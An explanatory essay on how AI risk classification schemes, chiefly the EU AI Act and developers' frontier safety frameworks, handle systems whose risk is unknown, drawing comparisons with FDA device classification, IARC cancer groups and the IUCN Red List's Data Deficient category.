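# How risk classification schemes should treat AI systems whose risk is unknown

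## What a risk class does, and how a system's risk can be unknown

A risk classification scheme for AI is a law, policy or guidance that sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do and attaches duties to each class. Often nobody can tell which class a system belongs in, because the system is new or its buyers have not yet decided how to use it. The scheme must still treat the system one way or another in the meantime, and that choice determines who bears the burden of the missing evidence.

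The best-known legal scheme is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most others alone. The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

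Companies that build the most capable models have written their own schemes, usually called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model passes one.

Banks have worked with something similar for longer. Since 2011, US regulators have issued joint guidance on the models banks use for decisions such as lending. The guidance centres on validation, an independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. The current version, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced with two other agencies in *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls for effort in proportion to the risk and excludes generative AI.

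### From a judgement to a duty

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* how legislators did most of the weighing in advance and in the abstract, rather than calculating the risk of each product, and then wrote criteria that companies apply to their own systems. On their reading, the Act's levels correspond to ordinary ways of managing a danger. Legislators avoid the worst risks by banning the systems, reduce significant ones through mandatory requirements, and accept the rest because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit.

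A tier is one class in a scheme together with its duties, so it reflects judgements about harm and about how much burden on developers is justified. Over-classification places a system in a higher tier than its true risk warrants, and the developer pays for safeguards that protect hardly anyone. Under-classification places a system too low, which leaves people exposed to harm that the scheme exists to control. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer under-classification, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose how to calculate their own risk.

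The Act's bottom level, "minimal risk", is a residual category for every system that meets none of the criteria for the levels above. Spam filters are in it because people understand them and they do little damage, but it also includes novel systems that no legislator had in mind.

### Measuring risk, or inferring it

Some schemes classify a system by its own properties, and others use proxies, which are facts that are easier to observe. The AI Act mostly uses proxies. A system counts as high-risk because of the sector of the product it goes into or because its use appears on a list, and for general-purpose models the Act relies partly on the amount of computation used in training. A conclusion that is drawn from a proxy and stands unless someone disproves it is a presumption.

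Under the Act, a system's tier depends on its intended use, which the European Commission determines from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. Two identical pieces of software can therefore fall into different tiers if their providers describe them differently.

Developers' frameworks rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, treated the three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High in AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the two stronger models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, which fell short of Critical, the top level. These evaluations measure ability, but how much harm follows from it depends on who gets access and what defences they meet. A capability score is therefore also a proxy for harm, though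 a much closer one than an entry on a list of uses.

The difference between classifying by proxy and classifying by measurement matters most when evidence about a system's risk is lacking. A proxy nearly always gives an answer, since a company can look up its product's sector whether or not anyone understands the product. If no one does, no one knows how closely that answer matches the real risk, and the classification doesn't show this. A scheme built on measurement can fail to produce a result, which is awkward for the people running it but at least makes the lack of knowledge visible.

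### Five ways not to know

A system's risk is unknown when the available evidence does not settle which tier it belongs in. This can be true even when there are many results. The evidence can fall short for different reasons, and the reason affects what anyone can do about it.

The simplest reason a system's risk can be unknown is that nobody has tested the system. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model, retrains it on chemistry papers and sells access to the result. The original developer's tests covered the model before it was retrained, and the firm has run none of its own. Large developers leave gaps too, because they have to prioritise some areas of testing over others. Anthropic prioritises biology, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which records each company's published tests.

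A system's risk can also remain unknown after testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company at first judged only that its unreleased model Astra "might reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Between those two judgements, Astra's tier was unknown even though OpenAI had already studied the model closely.

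The problem is harder when no valid test exists. The AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, including dignity and freedom from discrimination, and a system that ranks job applicants could harm both. It is unclear how to score the severity of that harm or combine it with a probability. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's official documents, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

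A valid test can also be missing because an existing one has stopped working. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. To rule out a higher level of autonomy, Anthropic had to show with enough confidence that the model had not passed the threshold for it, but the benchmarks it relied on were saturating. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up, where the threshold was 100-fold. A result like that means the benchmark can no longer be used to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, though it does not prove that the model has it.

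The risk of a general-purpose system can be unknown because its developer does not know how it will be used. A company that sells one chatbot for any office task does not know whether a customer will use it to polish emails or to screen job applicants. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, acknowledges that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems. Laboratory tests cannot supply that information, but a binding limit on uses might resolve the uncertainty. The European Commission proposes to treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses.

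Finally, a system may cause a type of harm that the scheme doesn't list. When EU legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, they included no explicit ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. They added one in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Fake intimate images existed well before 2024, so the legislators' mistake was perhaps more in underestimating the scale of the harm than in failing to imagine it. Developers' frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, since the frameworks concentrate on set categories such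 as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

More testing is the natural remedy for an untested system, and often for one with inconclusive results. It helps much less when the harm depends on the customer, or when nobody knows what to test for.

### Why "not shown to be dangerous" is a weak statement

Cancer researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts who sort chemicals and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 is for established human carcinogens, Group 2A for probable ones and Group 2B for possible ones. Group 3 is for agents "not classifiable" as to whether they cause cancer in humans. The groups don't measure how dangerous an agent is at a given dose.

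In the rules for its evaluations, IARC (2019) states that a Group 3 result often reflects significant gaps in research and "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety", though people often take it to mean safe. IARC can place an agent in Group 3 because there are no data, the data are poor, or good studies have conflicting results.

Evidence that an agent does *not* cause cancer is much harder to obtain. For studies of people, IARC asks for several high-quality ones that agree with each other, cover the full range of known human exposures, and statistically rule out all but a small increase in risk. Studies with follow-up much shorter than about 30 years cannot contribute, because some cancers take more than 20 years to appear. Even studies that meet these requirements support a conclusion only about the cancers, populations and exposure levels they covered. An agent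 with such a record can also be placed in Group 3, the same group as an agent nobody has examined, though the experts may add a sentence describing it as well studied.

IARC put the herbicide atrazine in Group 3 in 1998. The news site Common Dreams later wrote that IARC had found atrazine "not classifiable as carcinogenic to humans". The official phrase is "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", and the small change makes the absence of a finding sound more like a finding that atrazine doesn't cause cancer. In November 2025 IARC (2025) announced that it had moved atrazine to Group 2A, after 27 years in Group 3 during which farmers in much of the world sprayed it on their crops. The experts cited tumours in rats, evidence about biological mechanisms, and two studies, from 2001 and 2006, that linked the herbicide to one subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people. A single chemical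 cannot show how often Group 3 agents turn out to be harmful, especially as IARC gave this one priority because there was new evidence to examine.

Suppose one in ten AI systems of a certain type is dangerous, and a test for the danger never raises a false alarm. If the test catches nine out of ten dangerous systems, a clean result cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only two out of ten, a clean result leaves the chance at about 8%. With no test, the chance stays at 10%. In all three cases the system has not been shown to be dangerous, but only a clean result from the better test comes close to showing that it is safe.

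According to NIST, an inability to measure AI risks properly does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". Systems that resist measurement could still be more or less dangerous on average, but that claim would need evidence. The failure to measure is therefore not enough to justify a rule that puts every unmeasured system in the high tier, or one that exempts every such system from duties. Either rule needs a further argument about how likely these systems are to be dangerous, or about which mistake would do more harm.

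### Three answers, and a fourth thing that resembles one of them

A precautionary default puts a system of unknown risk in the high tier until the developer, who has the burden of proof, produces evidence that it belongs in a lower one. The firm with the retrained chemistry model would have to meet every high-tier duty from its first day of sales until it showed that the model was harmless enough for a lower tier.

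A provisional tier is a temporary class with interim safeguards, which the people running the scheme confirm or change when named evidence arrives. The chemistry firm might sell only to vetted laboratories, and keep logs, until a specified evaluation is complete. If the interim safeguards are heavy, a provisional tier can at first look much like a precautionary default. The difference is that everyone has committed in advance to a particular piece of evidence, which can move the system up or down. Without a named test or a date, a provisional tier is liable to become permanent.

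Deferral leaves a system unclassified and free of the scheme's special duties while it is in use. The chemistry firm could sell to anyone, subject to general law, until the authorities decided how to classify its system. US bank regulators chose deferral for generative and agentic AI. The OCC called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and placed them outside the 2026 guidance, though the agencies plan to ask for comment on how banks use them.

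Withholding keeps a system off the market until it has a class, whereas deferral leaves the class undecided without keeping the system off the market. The public bears whatever risk the system carries while a regulator defers, but when a developer withholds, it loses sales and its customers go without the system. OpenAI settled Astra's class before releasing the model, then released it with strengthened protections two days later, on the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Withholding does not remove all risk, because staff may be running the model inside the company, and OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release.

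A residual tier can have the same effect as deferring classification, even if no one decided to defer. An AI system that meets none of the Act's criteria faces no mandatory requirements, as if regulators had postponed the decision, but it is also labelled "minimal risk". That label makes its classification look settled, whereas a deferred system is openly unclassified. The system's best chance of being reassessed may be the annual review of the high-risk list that the European Commission describes.

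## The case for treating unknown risk as high risk

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for medicines, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. A drug maker has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and Hinton said this costs about a billion dollars. He said AI should face at least such a requirement, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

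Hinton's proposal amounts to a precautionary default. Its high tier mainly requires developers to obtain approval before sale, so the default would also keep a model of unknown risk off the market until its developer had produced the evidence. If the high tier imposed only lighter duties, such as keeping logs and reporting accidents, sales could continue.

The argument for a precautionary default is that rating a dangerous system too low can cause severe or irreversible harm, while the scheme can correct the mistake of rating a safe system too high. The argument also rests on the claims that the developer can produce the missing evidence more cheaply than anyone else, and that systems of unknown risk are no safer, on average, than systems whose risk is known.

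### Why the two mistakes are not equal

If a regulator mistakenly puts the small firm's retrained chemistry model in a low tier, a customer may learn from it how to make a nerve agent, and will still know how after the regulator corrects the tier. If the model is harmless and the regulator mistakenly puts it in the high tier, the firm loses some months of sales and has every reason to complain and bring evidence. A firm whose system is classified too low has no such reason, so that mistake can last until somebody gets hurt.

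This reasoning is a form of the precautionary principle. Milder versions of the principle, such as the one governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, hold only that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They allow a regulator to act early but don't settle who bears the burden of proof. A precautionary default needs the stronger version in the Earth Charter, which Parsons (2016) cites in *Why IUCN Should Replace “Data Deficient” Conservation Status*. That version puts the burden on whoever argues that an activity will not cause significant harm.

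The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, though he concedes that it is "extremely controversial" and hard to define. He proposes that we stop treating it as one rule. In his account, a usable version specifies a kind of harm, how much people must know about the danger, and what precaution follows. "Unknown means high risk" is incomplete because it leaves out the harm. A complete version for AI might put a model in the high tier if it could plausibly help someone cause mass casualties and nobody has ruled that out.

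Over-classification can be corrected only if the scheme has a working procedure for lowering a system's classification. Even then, the correction helps developers more than other people, because a firm can make up lost sales, but the change comes too late for a patient who needed the product last year.

The developer is better placed than an outsider to supply the evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who built it. An outsider would have to reconstruct much of that. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation that puts the burden on companies, which must demonstrate safety through testing, threat modelling and analysis before they may market a product. US aviation, drug and nuclear regulators already require much the same. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because the missing evidence is about the customers.

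Producing evidence is also a different job from judging it. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Hinton objects to companies acting as both player and referee. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation but still doubts that a lab's own assessment would be enough. Lorica does not think private testers are a sure solution either. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many shaky ones.

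### Are unknown cases more dangerous than average?

AI is too young to have much of a record of how systems whose risk was unknown turned out, but conservation biology has such a record for species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by extinction risk in its Red List. Assessors label a species Data Deficient when there is so little evidence that the species could be anything from critically endangered to safe. About one in seven assessed species has that label.

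In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning classifier on three quarters of 28,363 species whose status was already known, and tested it on the rest. They selected 270 predictors from more than 400 candidates, which included the size of a species' range and the roads, dams and pesticides within it. The classifier predicted that 56% of 7,699 Data Deficient species were threatened, compared with 28% of the species whose status was known. For Data Deficient amphibians, the figure was 85%.

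The classifier behind these predictions tends to overestimate threat. It flagged about 29% of the test species as threatened, when assessors had listed 25%. An update to the Red List gave Borgelt and colleagues a better check. After they had trained the classifier, assessors settled the status of 123 species that had been Data Deficient, and the classifier had got 94 of them right. It had predicted that 63 of the 123 were threatened. Assessors listed 62, about half, which is well above the rate for known species. The 123 may not be typical, since assessors can only settle a species' status once evidence about it has turned up.

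Lack of data and extinction risk go together in animals for a good reason. *Global priorities for conservation of reptilian phylogenetic diversity* found that Data Deficient land vertebrates have ranges about as small as those of threatened species and live under similar pressure from people. Living in one shrinking patch of forest makes a frog both hard to study and likely to die out.

Other methods give lower estimates of how many Data Deficient species are threatened. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* predicted that 29% of Data Deficient reptiles were threatened, compared with 21% of assessed ones. Borgelt and colleagues had put the Data Deficient figure at 59%. For mammals, *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series* estimated 22%, and Borgelt and colleagues 61%. Cazalis, Santini and colleagues (2023),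 in *Prioritizing the reassessment of data-deficient species on the IUCN Red List*, warn that models of this kind are poor at predicting any category except the safest. They also suspect that some assessors use the Data Deficient label too freely. Among birds, systematic use of indirect evidence, such as habitat loss, has reduced the share of species listed as Data Deficient to 0.4%.

A precautionary guess about whales and dolphins has so far turned out wrong. In 2016, Parsons proposed that the IUCN rename its Data Deficient category "assume threatened" and require anyone who wants to disturb a species to prove that it is not threatened. Parsons argued that officials were reading "data deficient" as "safe" and so saw no reason to pay for research. The main example was beaked whales, deep divers that are sensitive to naval sonar. Nineteen of the 21 listed species were Data Deficient, and Parsons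 thought many were probably vulnerable or endangered.

The IUCN's specialists have since reassessed nearly all whales and dolphins. The number of Data Deficient species fell from 45 in 2016 to 10 in 2025, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Red List Status of Cetaceans* (2025). Over the same period, threatened species rose from 15 to 24, but species in the safest category, Least Concern, rose from 22 to 49. Of the 16 beaked whales that now have a status, 12 are Least Concern, three are Near Threatened and one is Endangered. *Management and research efforts are failing dolphins, porpoises, and other toothed whales* suggests why the remaining unknown ones are probably not threatened either: they live in deep water, far from the heaviest human activity, which protects them but also makes them hard to study.

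How much risk to infer from missing evidence about an AI system depends on why the evidence is missing. Sometimes a model has become too capable for the existing tests to measure, as happened with the benchmarks Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, and it would be odd to expect such models to be safer than average. Missing evidence is less reason for concern with a spreadsheet add-in that nobody has tested because nobody could think of any harm it might do.

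Even where the claim holds, it doesn't show that an unknown system is probably dangerous. If Borgelt and colleagues are right, "assume threatened" would still be wrong for 44% of the species given that label. The case rests mostly on the difference between treating a safe system as dangerous and treating a dangerous one as safe. How much that difference justifies depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

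### Medical devices with no precedent

The United States has used a precautionary default for medical devices for half a century. The law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general controls, such as correct labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, which may include particular tests. Class III devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews the evidence for each product before anyone can sell it.

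Most makers of new devices never have to consider which class a device belongs in, because they file a notice, known as a 510(k), arguing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A device of a new type has no predicate, so under amendments that Congress passed in 1976 it falls into Class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk", as the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) explains. On a literal reading, even a simple, low-risk device of a new type would start out in the same class as an artificial heart valve.

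In 1997, 21 years after it made high risk the default class for novel devices, Congress added a dedicated way to move them to a lower class. The maker could file what became known as a De Novo request, asking the FDA to classify the device afresh by its actual risks. Congress wanted to stop the agency and the industry from wasting money on full approvals for devices that simpler controls could make safe. The process was clumsy at first, because a maker had to file a 510(k) that it might well expect to be rejected, wait for the FDA to find no equivalent device, and then send the De Novo request within 30 days. Congress did not let makers apply directly until 2012, and it dropped the 30-day limit in 2016.

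The burden stays on the maker. It has to describe the device, recommend a class with reasons, and explain every probable health risk it knows of or should know of and how to control each one. If the FDA agrees, the maker can start selling at once, and the decision creates a new device type that competitors can use as a predicate. If the FDA declines, the device stays in Class III and off the market unless the maker finds another route, such as full approval or a new request.

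The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide on a De Novo request. In practice the agency aims for 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. In fiscal year 2025, the standard fee was $162,235 for a De Novo request and $540,783 for premarket approval, with lower rates for small businesses. The clinical study behind a request can cost far more than either fee. In recent years the FDA has granted a few dozen De Novo requests a year and cleared roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route.

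AI devices have followed the same path. In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the FDA put it in Class II with special controls. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as its predicate. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites a count of more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by May 2024. Most of them had also used the 510(k) route.

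This is decent evidence that a strict default doesn't have to halt a technology, provided that there is a workable way out of the default class. But the count leaves out devices that firms abandoned because they could not afford the process. Software that reads retinas also has only one use, which a trial of 900 people can cover, whereas no trial of that size could cover the uses of a general-purpose model.

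The De Novo route is also a less direct precedent for unknown risk than it seems, because the applicant must already understand the new device well. The FDA generally turns away a device whose only reason for failing the 510(k) process was inadequate performance data. US law has a separate rule for poorly understood devices, restated in the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021). A device about which there is insufficient information goes into Class III if it also sustains life, matters greatly in preventing harm to health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Otherwise, the same statute puts it in Class I. This rule includes the harm condition that Steel asks for, which automatic Class III lacks.

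### Proposals to approve AI before release

*Certified Safe* argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for the most capable AI models, but also recommends steps for governments to take first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving in stages. At first, companies would only notify the government of a large training run. Later, they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already write. Eventually, they might need regulators' approval before starting certain runs. The precautionary default would then apply before the system exists, when the evidence can only concern what its developer expects.

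It is unclear whether regulators can rely that heavily on a safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

US law is still far from treating unknown risk as high risk. The three state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the federal government was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Some developers have applied a precautionary default to themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule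 out that further testing would show the model had passed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked Congress for a different rule. The draft would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government would in effect have to show danger, so a model of unknown risk would stay on sale.

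### Objections

Precaution can also harm people. Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that there are risks on every side of a decision, so a principle that forbids any step that might do serious harm will also forbid the regulation itself. One of his examples is the approval of medicines. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Software that spots strokes on brain scans would raise the same problem. If a hospital has to wait a year for it, some people will suffer strokes that the software would have caught in time, and nobody will be able to identify them.

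Steel's reply relies on proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that no version of the principle may both recommend and advise against the same precaution. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. The version "take precautions against anything that might kill people" is inconsistent because it counts equally against releasing the stroke software and delaying it. If the rule covers only catastrophes that kill thousands, delaying the stroke software no longer triggers it, but releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon still does. Sunstein's position is fairly close to this, since he accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe. Both positions leave room for a precautionary default where there is a plausible route to disaster, but neither supports one that covers every unmeasured system.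 The stroke software would need an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

A high default also favours large firms. Much of the cost of proving safety is the same whatever the company's size, and a handful of AI developers could pay Hinton's billion dollars while most could not pay a hundredth of it. Lower fees for small businesses help a little. So does the predicate system, which lets later companies use a classification that the first company paid for, though this is hard on the first company if it is small. Regulators can also confine the default to the largest models, as the EU does when it presumes risk from the computation used in training. But exempting firms merely for being small would defeat the purpose, because the chemistry firm is small too. The policy probably cannot avoid giving large companies some advantage, and its defenders would do better to admit that.

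Another objection to automatic Class III is that novelty is a poor sign of danger. A new device may be trivial, while an old one may cause harm that people have got used to. Congress largely conceded this when it created the De Novo route. The objection is weaker against a default that requires both missing evidence and a plausible severe harm, as in the FDA's rule for poorly understood devices. Someone still has to judge what is plausible before the evidence is in, and Lorica's question about who sets the criteria applies to that judgement as much as to the final one.

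Finally, a tier that holds everything can't separate the most dangerous systems from the rest. On the Red List, for example, 39% of freshwater decapods, a group that includes crabs and crayfish, are Data Deficient. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* puts the threatened share of decapods at 18% if none of those species is in danger and 58% if all of them are. Under an "assume threatened" rule, about two thirds of the decapods on the threatened list would be there only because nobody knew enough about them. Such a list would give little help to a conservation agency with money for only a few rescues. For their best estimate, IUCN statisticians assume that unknown species are threatened as often as known ones, and they publish the two extremes beside it. That works for a percentage, but a regulator has to classify each system individually.

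Defenders can answer that the high tier will empty as developers provide evidence, and that an unpleasant label gives them a reason to hurry. Parsons hoped "assume threatened" would have this effect. That effect depends on tests that can settle whether a system is dangerous, and on a regulator with enough staff to read the results. Narrower rules would also help, though perhaps less than we would like. The philosopher Colin Klein, who follows Steel in treating the precautionary principle as a guide for making rules, expects any laws built on it to be coarser than we would want. To show which systems have been found dangerous, a regulator could keep two lists within the high tier, one for systems with evidence of danger and one for systems with no evidence either way, and apply the same strict safeguards to both.

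## What the EU AI Act presumes when evidence is missing

The EU's AI Act has no general rule for systems of unknown risk. It presumes high risk only for general-purpose models trained with an enormous amount of computation and for systems whose intended use is listed in the Act. In both cases the burden of proof falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system or had it developed. Most other systems start with no special duties, and nobody has to show that their risk is low.

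Whether a provider benefits from measuring its system's risk therefore depends on which rule applies. Under several rules, even a careful measurement cannot improve the system's legal position and can worsen it.

### Large general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. The Act has an upper tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers of models in this tier must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

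Under the amended law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

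According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The computation figure therefore determines who bears the burden of proof, and a provider with good enough evidence can still get its model out of the tier.

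The timing makes this harder. Companies plan large training runs, so a provider will often know in advance that it will cross the threshold, and the two-week notification period then starts before there is a finished model to test. The provider's arguments have to accompany the notification, so on a literal reading it would have to argue from smaller models or from the design, and the evaluation that could best support its case would come too late.

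The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. As worded, this right covers only designated models. Article 52 doesn't say when a provider that failed to rebut the computation presumption can ask for a reassessment.

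Article 52 also does not require the Commission to publish providers' arguments or its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, only a list of the models in the tier. A company preparing a rebuttal may therefore have trouble finding out what evidence was or wasn't enough for other providers.

A provider whose model is above the threshold has little to gain from not knowing the model's risk. The provider can get the model out of the tier only by presenting evidence, and if the model stays in, the provider has to evaluate it anyway.

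Below the threshold, by contrast, providers have an incentive not to test their models. A provider that finds high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks. The same duty applies if the model has those capabilities but was never tested, but then the provider has no findings to report. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, but only if it learns that the model exists. This gap will grow if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the old figure applies until it does.

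Once a model is in the systemic-risk tier, its provider must decide how to treat an inconclusive test. The main guidance is a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if it stays within those limits. They also agree to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their evaluations failed to reveal everything the model can do. An inconclusive result should therefore count against the model, but how much depends on the margin, which the provider itself proposes. A provider with better tests can justify a smaller margin.

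### Uses on the high-risk list

The second presumption covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. If a system is intended for one of these uses, it is high-risk regardless of how much is known about its effects. The provider then has to manage the system's risks, document it in detail, assess whether it conforms to the rules, declare that it does, and register it in an EU database.

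Some listed systems can escape. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four exceptions, which cover a system intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

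None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about an individual.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply these exceptions to hiring, among other fields. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm blog post, collects the examples. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk. A CV parser, which pulls the contents of a CV into a standard form, falls under an exception, and so does a tool that schedules interviews. Software that writes job descriptions also falls under an exception if it only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into prose, which is a narrow procedural task, but not if it works out from a rough outline which qualifications the job needs.

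All four conditions for exemption depend on what the system is for, not on how much harm it does. Under the law, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but this rule applies where one of the four conditions is met. Data Protection Report reads the draft guidelines as making the conditions exhaustive, with no general exemption for harmless systems. On the same reading, a provider whose system meets one condition need not separately assess whether it poses a significant risk.

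Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, says instead that to be exempt, a system must both avoid significant risk and meet one of the conditions. The European Commission seems closer to the law firm's view. Its draft text on Annex III allows a provider to exempt a system that does no profiling if the provider can demonstrate one of the four conditions. The draft does not require separate proof of low risk at that point.

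If a company ran a five-year trial showing that its CV-ranking tool discriminates less than human recruiters do, the tool would still stay in the high tier, because ranking candidates is not among the four exceptions. If another company sold a CV parser that garbled foreign qualifications, and applicants lost interviews as a result, it would have to describe the parser's task correctly to claim its exception, but it would not have to find out about the garbling. Measuring harm doesn't help either company with classification, though the first will need its evidence later to meet the high tier's requirements on accuracy and risk management.

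Evidence can change the rule for all providers, though. The Commission may add an exception if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete an exception if such evidence shows that people need the protection. A provider that paid for such a study would share any benefit with competitors that paid nothing.

The draft also blocks two ways of avoiding the list. A provider can't lower a system's tier merely by adding a human who approves its output, since that doesn't change what the system is for. And if a provider splits the work among several small programs or agents whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission would treat them as one system, even where a single module could have claimed an exception by itself.

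### Claiming an exception, and getting it wrong

A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask for it. The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty, which the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the recitals. But to reduce paperwork, the EU removed two items from the database entry, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. Outsiders will still be able to see in the database which exception a provider has claimed, but not the provider's reasoning.

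Authorities can overrule the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an excepted system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider faces fines if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake mostly just has to comply later than it should have.

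A provider has some reason to avoid studying how people use its system, because the findings could be used against it. For example, an internal study of a tool that supposedly only prepares files for recruiters might find that they almost never depart from the order in which the tool presents the files. The study would help the company understand its product, but it would also help an authority argue that the company knew the tool was shaping decisions. Without the study, the company's mistake about the tool's role would look more innocent.

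Article 80 deals only with systems whose providers have claimed one of the exceptions. A provider that decides its system's use is not on the list at all does not have to file an assessment under Article 6 or register an exception, so in a borderline case this is less work than claiming an exception. Authorities supervise that judgement too, but they have no database entry to start from.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

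Secure Privacy's guide says that the draft guidelines resolve genuine doubt about a system's classification in favour of high risk. If so, they would give the Act something close to a precautionary default. The guide adds that an authority with doubts about a classification can require the provider to treat the system as high-risk.

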